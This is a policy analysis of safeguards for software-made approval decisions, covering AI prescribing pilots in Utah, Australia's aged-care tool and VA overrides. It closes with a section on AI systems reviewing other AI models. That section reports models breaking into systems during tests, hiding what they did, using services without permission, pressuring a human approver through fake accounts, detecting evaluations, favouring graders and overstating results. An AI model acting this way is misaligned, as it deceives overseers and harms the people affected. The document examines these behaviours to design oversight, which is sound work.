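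The agency first writes down the conditions for approval and the kinds of case the software may decide. Utah has done this for several companies whose AI prescribes medicine under temporary exemptions from state rules. Nolla Health's AI, for example, may prescribe only drugs applied to the skin, and only to adults with milder acne. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must block or hand over patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or organ impairment. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause serious birth defects.

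Another company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions. Its list of drugs eligible for renewal began with 192, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), but now omits two of them, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the AI to check a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.

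Referrals cost a company money because physicians have to handle them. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. An agency that runs its own software needs a similar rule, since managers with a backlog will want fewer referrals too.

Novel cases are harder to detect than incomplete ones. Software can easily detect a missing test report, but a model may classify a new kind of device as a slightly odd example of an old kind. The agency therefore shouldn't rely on the model to flag unusual cases. A rule engine could compare each device's intended use, materials and power source with those in the cases the agency tested, and refer anything unfamiliar to a person. This will refer some ordinary products unnecessarily, which is acceptable at the start.

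### Running it silently first

In silent operation, the software receives real applications and records what it would have decided, while officials decide every case without seeing its answer. This reveals problems that a tidy set of test files may not include, such as blurry scans and contradictory forms.

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool uses an algorithm to decide how much government-funded help an older person receives at home. After a three-month trial with 22,002 assessments in 2023, consultants advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding directly, according to papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law.

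The department later refined the algorithm with data from more than 200,000 further assessments. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman objected in October 2026 that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A silent trial is good evidence only if the agency then uses the same version of the tool and the same criteria.

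When the software and the official disagree, the agency shouldn't assume that either is right. It can give two experts the file and both conclusions, in the same format and labelled A and B, so that the experts don't know which came from the software. They should also examine a random sample of cases where the software and the official agreed, since both may have missed the same thing.

### How many clean cases are enough?

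Suppose the experts check $n$ of the machine's approvals and find no errors. If its true rate of false approvals is $r$ and the cases are independent, the probability of a clean result is $(1-r)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small rates, $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$, which gives

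$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approval in 10,000 is wrong, an agency needs about 30,000 approvals with known outcomes and no errors among them. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Even with an error rate of one in 10,000, a machine that approved all 75 million import lines the FDA handled in 2025 could make 7,500 false approvals a year.

One error among the 30,000 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the agency would then need roughly 47,000 cases to meet its target. Even a machine with a true error rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one false approval in 30,000 cases. The agency should therefore decide before the trial how many cases it will check and how many errors it will accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain an error away.

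Planting unsafe applications among the real ones can reduce the number of cases needed for a test. Suppose 1% of real applications are unsafe, and the machine catches all 300 unsafe ones that the agency plants. By the rule of three, it probably misses fewer than 1% of unsafe applications, so fewer than one application in 10,000 will be both unsafe and approved. But experts can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

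Real cases are often less independent than the formula assumes. If 30,000 import lines come from 300 factories, and each factory's goods are either all safe or all contaminated, the agency has in effect tested only 300 cases. The upper limit is then 1%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 30,000 independent cases. The agency can also infer little from a clean record about a new supplier or a new type of fraud.

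The rule also ignores how serious each error is. One false approval in 10,000 may be tolerable for garden sheds but not for reactors, and no country will ever issue the 30,000 reactor licences needed to demonstrate even that rate. For reactors, a regulator would have to rely on engineering analysis and simulated faults, or on machine-checkable proofs for the few requirements that people can express mathematically.

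The evidence is also weaker when harm takes years to appear. Suppose the faults in a type of implant become apparent at a steady rate over ten years. After one year, only a tenth of the faulty models will have shown their faults, so 30,000 approvals with no reported failures are compatible with one false approval in 1,000. Waiting longer would help, but by then the agency may be using different software.

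### Utah's staged handover

Utah reduces human review of AI prescribing in stages. In Doctronic's original plan, physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. Nolla's AI, which began issuing new prescriptions in October 2026, has shorter stages. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

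The state's own description of such pilots is stricter in some respects. Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that must always block the prescription.

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports early results from the physician reviews in Doctronic's first stage. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

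For every 1,000 requests, the AI therefore recommended about 655 renewals that physicians accepted and 65 that they would have delayed. It also referred about 87 patients unnecessarily. Most of the 65 renewals might have caused no harm, but physicians accepted only 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, so Doctronic would not meet the 95% standard that Utah describes for pilots like Nolla's. The benchmarks in Doctronic's draft agreement list what to measure but don't set passing scores.

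The agreement rate may also overstate the AI's performance, because physicians judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewing physician might never learn of it. Having a physician independently interview a random sample of patients would expose such gaps. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample behind the agreement rate was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has since begun an independent review.

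The table shows how far a clean record at each stage would rule out rare harms, assuming one decision per patient and a reviewer who recognises every problem.

| Patients reviewed | Error rate that a clean record can't rule out | Chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 3% | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 1.2% | 22% |
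| 500 (Nolla, both early stages) | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, both early stages) | 0.24% | 71% |

The stages are good at revealing common mistakes, such as renewing a drug without the usual blood test, but they will often miss a serious problem that affects one patient in 1,000. Checking a sample of decisions afterwards finds such problems only slowly. If the AI makes 1,000 decisions a month and physicians check 10% of them, they will see such a case about once every ten months, while nine others go unexamined.

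This is probably acceptable for acne creams, which patients can stop using. It is much less reassuring for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, because an overlooked interaction with another drug could cause a fatal bleed. To find rare harms, the state would need to track every patient's outcomes, for example by linking prescriptions to hospital admissions.

Under Utah's original design, Doctronic advanced after 250 patients in total, so it could have earned its independence mainly on blood pressure pills. Utah has made an important improvement by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. The state must still approve the move.

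### Reversing a single decision

Even well-tested software sometimes gets a case wrong. The VA lets its staff override the rule engine that helps them rate veterans' disabilities. The VA inspector general's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that staff made 50,800 overrides in six months of 2024. About 5,200 were unwarranted, and another 4,700 were correct but lacked a valid justification.

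Most of these problems arose when staff dismissed a warning that they were counting the same symptom twice. In one case, an employee used a veteran's foot pain to support separate ratings for flat feet and plantar fasciitis, an inflammation of the sole, so the VA overpaid about \$3,700. But roughly nine in ten overrides were right. Removing the power to override would therefore have caused far more errors than it prevented, unless the VA had first fixed the rules that staff were correcting.

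The software recorded every override, but almost nobody used the records. The VA dropped its procedures for routine reviews in 2019, and some managers and quality checkers didn't know the review tools existed. One office had more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review. The VA had never published guidance on what counts as a valid justification. It has accepted all the inspector general's recommendations and plans to finish a new dashboard by the end of 2026.

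The inspector general's sample included 24 overrides of a calculator that rates disabilities, and all were warranted. But the VA's own review in the 2025 financial year, which focused on overrides of that calculator, found only about 64% of them accurate. At that rate, 24 correct overrides in a row would be almost impossible, so the two reviews must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of case. An agency therefore has to define what makes an override correct before it can measure the error rate.

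Australia has gone too far the other way. Many reports say aged-care assessors can't override the Integrated Assessment Tool, which is true for ongoing home support. The department's guidance from October 2025 allows overrides only to recommend short-term care, such as end-of-life support, or residential care. Assessors may not move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another, even if they think the result is clinically wrong. Liao, a writer on aged care, notes that early guidance had promised an override. A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove it before the 2024–25 budget (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*).

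The department wants people with the same needs to get the same support from a limited budget. This is a legitimate aim, since generous assessors could otherwise favour their own clients. But a rule against overrides can't produce fair results when the algorithm doesn't account for something important about a person. The Ombudsman did not establish how often this happens.

The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Critics call this a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing helps if the assessor made a mistake, but if the algorithm is wrong, the assessor may be tempted to change accurate answers until it produces the right level. The department would then have no record of the disagreement and would have false data for improving the tool.

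Pressure for a proper override is growing. An opposition senator has introduced a bill to restore it (HelloCare (2026)), and the Ombudsman has recommended legislation. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil (2026)) reports that a Senate committee called in November for immediate changes to the law. The government plans only a review route for exceptional circumstances, from January 2027.

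For safety approvals, overriding a rejection should be harder than overriding an approval. Any qualified reviewer or inspector should be able to stop an approval alone, because stopping one by mistake usually only causes a delay. Approving something that has failed a written condition should require a second person's signature. In both cases, the reviewer should record which finding was wrong and what evidence contradicts it, and someone outside the team should check a sample of overrides every month.

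### Suspending a whole class of decisions

One false approval may be the first sign of hundreds with the same fault, so somebody needs the power to stop the software before anyone fully understands the problem. Utah requires companies with pilots like Nolla's to report a serious injury or critical failure within 24 hours. Once a company reports one, the AI's independent decisions pause immediately and every case goes back to physicians. Speed also matters in import screening, where the FDA's new national system alerts all other ports when the agency finds a dangerous product at one.

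An agency should also set a trigger for errors that cause no obvious injury. If it expects one false approval in 10,000 and checks 3,000 approvals a month, it should find about one every three months. Finding three or more in a month would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time, so the agency could investigate when it finds two and automatically suspend that class of approvals when it finds three.

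The power to suspend shouldn't belong only to people who want the project to succeed. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

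That was a reasonable answer at the time, but it would no longer apply once the AI issued renewals alone. The state can cancel the pilot at any time, but the board can only advise. The AI office that runs the programme must encourage innovation as well as protect the public, so it may be slow to stop a promising pilot. The board now has a working group that meets the office regularly. It would be safer still to let the board impose a short pause by itself while the office and the licensing division decide what to do.

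In a larger agency, the official who runs the system and an independent safety officer should each be able to suspend it. Restarting it should require the agency head's approval and a test that covers the fault. The vendor should be able to request a suspension but never lift one.

### Withdrawing approvals that people rely on

Even after the agency switches off the software, it has to find the products the software approved before it can recall them. Its log should therefore link each approval to the software version, the application as submitted, the finding on each condition and the evidence for that finding. The log should also record overrides and later injuries, and staff must be able to search it by version or by rule. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to log every decision point, but the VA found that records are of little use if people have to page through them one screen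 at a time.

Most approvals from a faulty version will still be correct. The agency can run a corrected version on all the approved cases and have people examine every case where the decision changes, along with a random sample of the rest. Withdrawing all the approvals at once would be simpler, but it could take useful products from people who need them.

The remedy also depends on what people have done since the approval. The agency can stop new sales of a faulty pacemaker immediately, but removing the device from a patient's chest may be more dangerous than leaving it in. Patients might instead need a warning, a software repair or extra check-ups. Software can list the affected products, but an accountable official should choose the remedy.

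Agencies also make mistakes when they take benefits away. Federal law requires the VA to notify veterans before it reduces their disability benefits. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) found that staff did not always follow the law on due process. According to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*, staff mishandled an estimated 9,300 of 27,100 cases from 2024, or about 34%.

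A person who lives on a benefit should have a chance to respond before losing it. If a product is dangerous, people could die while the agency waits for a response, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets federal agencies skip the usual notice when public health or safety requires it. The company can have its hearing afterwards.

### Keeping the system safe over time

A clean record is evidence only about the version of the software that produced it. Doctronic's agreement anticipates training the AI on clinical outcomes and regularly updating its safety limits, but the original stages were defined by the number of patients, not by software version. The 1,251st patient might therefore have used a rather different system from the one physicians had reviewed.

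An agency can test an update without starting again by running the old and new versions on the same 50,000 past applications and having experts review every case in which the answers differ. Reviewing 400 such cases may take a few weeks. Both versions can give the same wrong answer, so the agency also needs to test the new version on planted faults and run it silently for a short period. It should keep the old version available in case it has to switch back.

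Applicants will also adapt to the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a report issued after three months of the renewal pilot, records no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to manipulate the AI had found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. This is somewhat reassuring for prescriptions, but less so for approvals where a company has millions of dollars at stake and therefore more reason to manipulate the AI.

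A company could keep rewording an unsafe application until the software approves it, so the agency should send any resubmission to a person, who can compare it with the earlier versions. Before launch, the agency should hire testers to hide instructions in documents, bury bad results and rewrite the same facts more persuasively. Utah's ban on controlled substances suggests also putting the most important limits in separate fixed rules that no wording can change.

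Someone other than the vendor or the agency should audit the system. Utah says that independent firms and academic health organisations review records from pilots like Nolla's and test their safeguards. A good auditor would also choose the sample, see the original applications and publish the results. Australia's Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with the Robodebt royal commission's recommendation for a body to audit automated decisions. The department published information about its algorithm in October 2026, but it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce people's results.

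A suspension is practical only if enough people can take over, so an agency should give the software no more decisions than its reserve staff could handle, perhaps with longer waiting times announced in advance. It should also practise by switching the software off for a day or two each year.

### The checks together

| Check | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Written list of eligible cases | The software decides cases that nobody tested |
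| Automatic referral of incomplete or unfamiliar cases | The software guesses |
| Silent operation of the final version | Faults appear only with real applications or new criteria |
| Blind judging of disagreements and some agreements | Experts favour one side, or miss errors that both sides make |
| Planted unsafe applications | Real ones are too rare to test the software |
| Separate stages for each type of case | A good record on easy cases hides a bad one on hard cases |
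| Random checks after handover | Nobody reports false approvals |
| Reversal with a recorded reason | The software is wrong about one case, or staff override it carelessly |
| Power to suspend a class | One fault repeats in every similar case |
| Searchable log and a withdrawal plan | Faulty products stay in use after the software stops |
| New tests after each update | A new version changes the standard for approval |
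| Hostile testing and human review of resubmissions | Applicants learn what the software likes |
| Independent audit | The vendor or agency overlooks its own errors |
| Reserve staff and a limit on volume | The agency can't afford to switch the software off |

In an invented example of how these checks might work, a city receives 40,000 applications a year to install home electric car chargers. It wants an AI to read the electricians' documents and a rule engine to check that the charger won't overload the wiring. A human review costs \$50, and a false approval does \$50,000 of damage on average, so the city sets a ceiling of ten false approvals in 10,000. It excludes apartment buildings and unusually powerful chargers, which leaves 30,000 applications.

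During a silent year, the software would have approved 27,000 of them. Engineers blindly review every case where the software and staff disagreed and find six false approvals, which gives an upper limit of 4.4 in 10,000. They also check 6,000 random cases that both approved and find no errors, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5 in 10,000 for errors that both made. Together the limits total 9.4 in 10,000, just under the ceiling. The 6,000 checks cost \$300,000, but automation could save the city up to \$1.35 million a year.

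Four of the six errors involve one brand of electrical panel, so the city excludes that brand. For three months, staff confirm each permit before the software issues it, and for the next three they review each one within a week. After that they check a random 5%, or about 112 permits a month. If a new fault affects 1% of permits, these checks have a 68% chance of finding it in the first month and 97% within three months.

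The following year, an inspector finds an overloaded panel and refuses to let the owner switch on the charger. A recent update has made the AI misread handwritten calculations, which were rare in the test files. The official who runs the system suspends approvals for handwritten applications that afternoon. Staff use the log to find the 310 permits that the new version granted for such applications. They recheck them all in about 100 hours and find nine unsafe. The city tells those nine households to stop charging immediately and withdraws their permits. The other 301 permits remain valid. Staff handle handwritten applications until a corrected version has passed a test on 3,000 handwritten applications and the head of the permit office has approved the restart.

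## Should AI systems approve other AI systems?

Sometimes the product awaiting approval is an AI model. American law doesn't require a licence to release a general-purpose model, so a developer's decision to release one is not yet an approval decision in the legal sense. But developers already use AI to review evidence about their models, and any future licensing agency would be tempted to do the same.

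Speed is one reason to have AI systems approve other AI systems. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A three-month review of GPT-6 Astra that began at its launch would have ended after GPT-6.2 Astra was in use.

There is also too much evidence for people to read. After learning that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken nearly 400 people a year.

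Both the reviewer and the system it reviewed were therefore Claude models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to motivated reasoning, and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that can persuade itself that a break-in is acceptable might accept the same excuse when it reviews another model. Drug approval doesn't have this problem, because a drug's defects don't affect the reviewer's judgment.

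### Companies decide and outsiders comment

For now, each developer mostly decides for itself. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). At the time, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By late September, both companies had reported slowing some training to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

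OpenAI also requires new models to undergo an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI says this can block even internal use. In September the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model tried to hide what it had and hadn't done, and used outside services without asking permission.

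So a company's own tests can lead it to hold back a valuable product. But OpenAI wrote the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result, and outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. A company can also change its rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint that Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

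Outside assessors check some of the companies' reasoning. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment of Anthropic's models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR has since tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions but not its arguments. Anthropic surveyed its staff for a February 2026 report on whether its models could automate research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

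In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. An approval given for that reason has to expire when a more capable model arrives.

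In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Both reviews appeared at least three months after the date they covered, so they could only influence later decisions.

AI companies are starting to give outside assessors closer access to their work. Amodei pledged in September to embed evaluators in Anthropic and compared them to bank supervisors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

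Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published the terms, and giving up the veto is a real concession. But METR can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can penalise the bank.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. Because new models arrive every few months, an annual audit will probably examine how a company makes its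 release decisions rather than each decision.

The US government can also stop a model more directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

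Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. The lack of standards is an even bigger obstacle when the auditor is a machine, because an AI reviewing another AI has no equivalent of the electrical code that SolarAPP+ can rely on.

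### How reliable are AI reviewers?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, so an AI system is already commenting on the argument for trusting AI systems. There is little public evidence on how good such reviews are.

Anthropic's scan of 9.2 million transcripts for break-ins found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is limited evidence of how reliably a reviewer catches such incidents, because one that catches only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$). An earlier, quicker scan relied on a search by AI agents, which overlooked the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Anthropic found those transcripts only while assembling material for METR.

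Another difficulty is that the model under review, unlike a heart valve, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model tried to manipulate a human approver, using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

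Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected the evaluation. An approver would want to release a model in the first case and keep testing it in the second, but the test scores would look the same. The problem may be growing, because OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

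Training can also teach a model to please whoever grades it. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. A model that adopts a coding style its grader rewards, for example, may do so because it assumes the user likes that style too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by training each model on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observing whose wishes the model followed.

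One study compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run and found that the later versions sided more with the grader. The model is old and the run left out safety training, so the result shows a tendency of the training method rather than the behaviour of current products. It still suggests that if an agency rewards an AI reviewer for agreeing with officials, the reviewer might learn to predict what they will accept instead of looking for faults.

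AI systems may exaggerate when they report on their own work. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. If a developer used an AI to write up its safety tests and the regulator's AI read only the write-up, the regulator could approve a model based on exaggerated results. The reviewing AI should get the raw results and, where possible, rerun the tests.

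Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of the flaws ($0.1 \times 0.1$). If one misses half of the flaws that the other misses, both miss 5%, and for two copies of the same model this could be close to 10%. An agency could choose reviewers from different developers, but models trained on similar text by similar methods may still miss the same flaws. Planting known flaws would show how much the reviewers' mistakes overlap.

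On this evidence, AI reviewers are more useful for raising alarms than for giving approvals. If Claude flags a harmless transcript, somebody wastes a few minutes checking it, but an agency that treats the absence of a flag as clearance will miss any flaw that the reviewer shares with the model.

### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo's 2025 paper on delegating AI governance compares overseeing AI to overseeing government agencies. Congress creates agencies that know more than it does about drugs or reactors, and the courts that review their decisions are less expert too. Agencies may also drift from their purpose, for example by growing too close to the industry they regulate. People who oversee a capable AI similarly know less than it does and are unsure of its aims, so Caputo draws five lessons from administrative law.

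Overseers of government agencies can strike a balance. If they interfere constantly, they lose the benefit of the agency's expertise, and if they never interfere, the agency may pursue its own aims. In 2024 the US Supreme Court decided that judges had been giving agencies too much freedom to interpret the laws that create them. By the same reasoning, an AI reviewer shouldn't decide for itself what its mandate covers.

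Delegation should also be limited. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that people themselves should perhaps design critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous military AI, or closely instruct and oversee any AI that does so.

When overseers can't judge the substance of a decision, they can insist on procedure. A court that knows little chemistry can still check whether an agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence. Caputo would require AI to give reasons and consider all the evidence as well. Public participation also helps, since people affected by a rule often know things that officials don't. An AI making governance decisions would have to consider public comments and respond to them rationally.

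Caputo's last lesson is that relying on someone more competent isn't always a mistake. Congress would have to rebuild itself completely to do its agencies' work, and that would undermine its purpose as a representative body. AI might eventually allow better government than agencies run by people can provide.

Caputo applies these ideas to the thresholds that determine when a developer must fully evaluate a model. With clear instructions, an AI could study the model's abilities and the dangers outside the company, then propose a threshold, such as a full evaluation for any model that completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks. An accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. Caputo also considers letting AI direct red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, while a person approves any large shifts in their work.

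The threshold example is sensible, because a person can question one number at length before accepting it. But each new model raises the question of whether it has crossed the threshold, and METR's November review shows that people can disagree about the answer. Directing red teams is riskier than it seems, because an AI that shares the tested model's blind spots could keep sending testers to the wrong places without ever proposing a shift large enough to need sign-off.

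Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law won't fit many AI governance problems. The comparison is weakest where oversight depends on an agency being made up of people. Officials argue with each other, and some resign or complain to Congress when their agency acts wrongly. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake without any of them objecting. Courts are also separate from the agencies they review, whereas an AI overseer may come from the same training process as the AI it oversees. And judges can take years to decide a case, and by then the model would be obsolete.

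The instructions also come from a different source. Congress answers to voters, but a developer that uses AI to review its own products writes the reviewer's instructions itself. Even clear instructions from a company in a hurry don't offer the protection of a principle set by a legislature.

Caputo would reply that people may come to understand an AI's decisions better than an official's by studying the model's inner workings and written reasoning. That would be an advantage, but it depends on methods that are still unproven, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

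### Proofs that anyone can check

An agency wouldn't need to trust the AI if the AI supplied something a simple program could verify. Anthropic and the company Theorem tried this on 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote mathematical proofs of security properties for the libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

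Such a proof begins with a precise statement, for example that a program never reads memory outside the space assigned to it. Claude writes a chain of logical steps from the program's code to that statement. A separate program, the proof checker, then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if Claude has made a mistake or tried to cheat. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but checking one is mechanical, much as a completed sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

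Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every possible input. An input of just 100 bytes has $256^{100}$ possible values, which is more than $10^{240}$, so nobody could try them all.

The guarantee is still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 entry points, which are places where test programs feed data into the libraries. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover other ways of using the libraries or faults in a real processor. They also rule out only particular failures and don't show that the software does its job, so a dosing program could run without crashing and still recommend ten times the right dose every time.

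Within those limits, an agency could let the checker's result trigger a binding approval. Engineers would choose the statement to prove and make sure it captures what they care about. The AI would write the proof, and it wouldn't matter whether the AI was honest. People would still have to trust the checker and the description of the hardware, but experts could examine both thoroughly and then reuse them for thousands of approvals. If the AI had repaired the code first, the approval would apply only to the repaired version.

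Most safety claims about AI models can't yet take this form. A program's memory limits can be defined exactly, but nobody has written an equally exact definition of "never deceives its users" or "won't help anyone make a biological weapon". Those claims depend on what words mean to people and what people do with those words. Even with a definition, the proof would have to cover every possible conversation with a learned model, which has no written rules to reason from.

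Proofs could help sooner with the ordinary software around a model, such as the barrier meant to keep it off the internet during tests. But a proof that the barrier works when people configure it correctly would not have prevented the break-ins that led Anthropic to search its transcripts. Anthropic found that someone had misconfigured the test environment, so Claude had internet access even though it had been told it did not.
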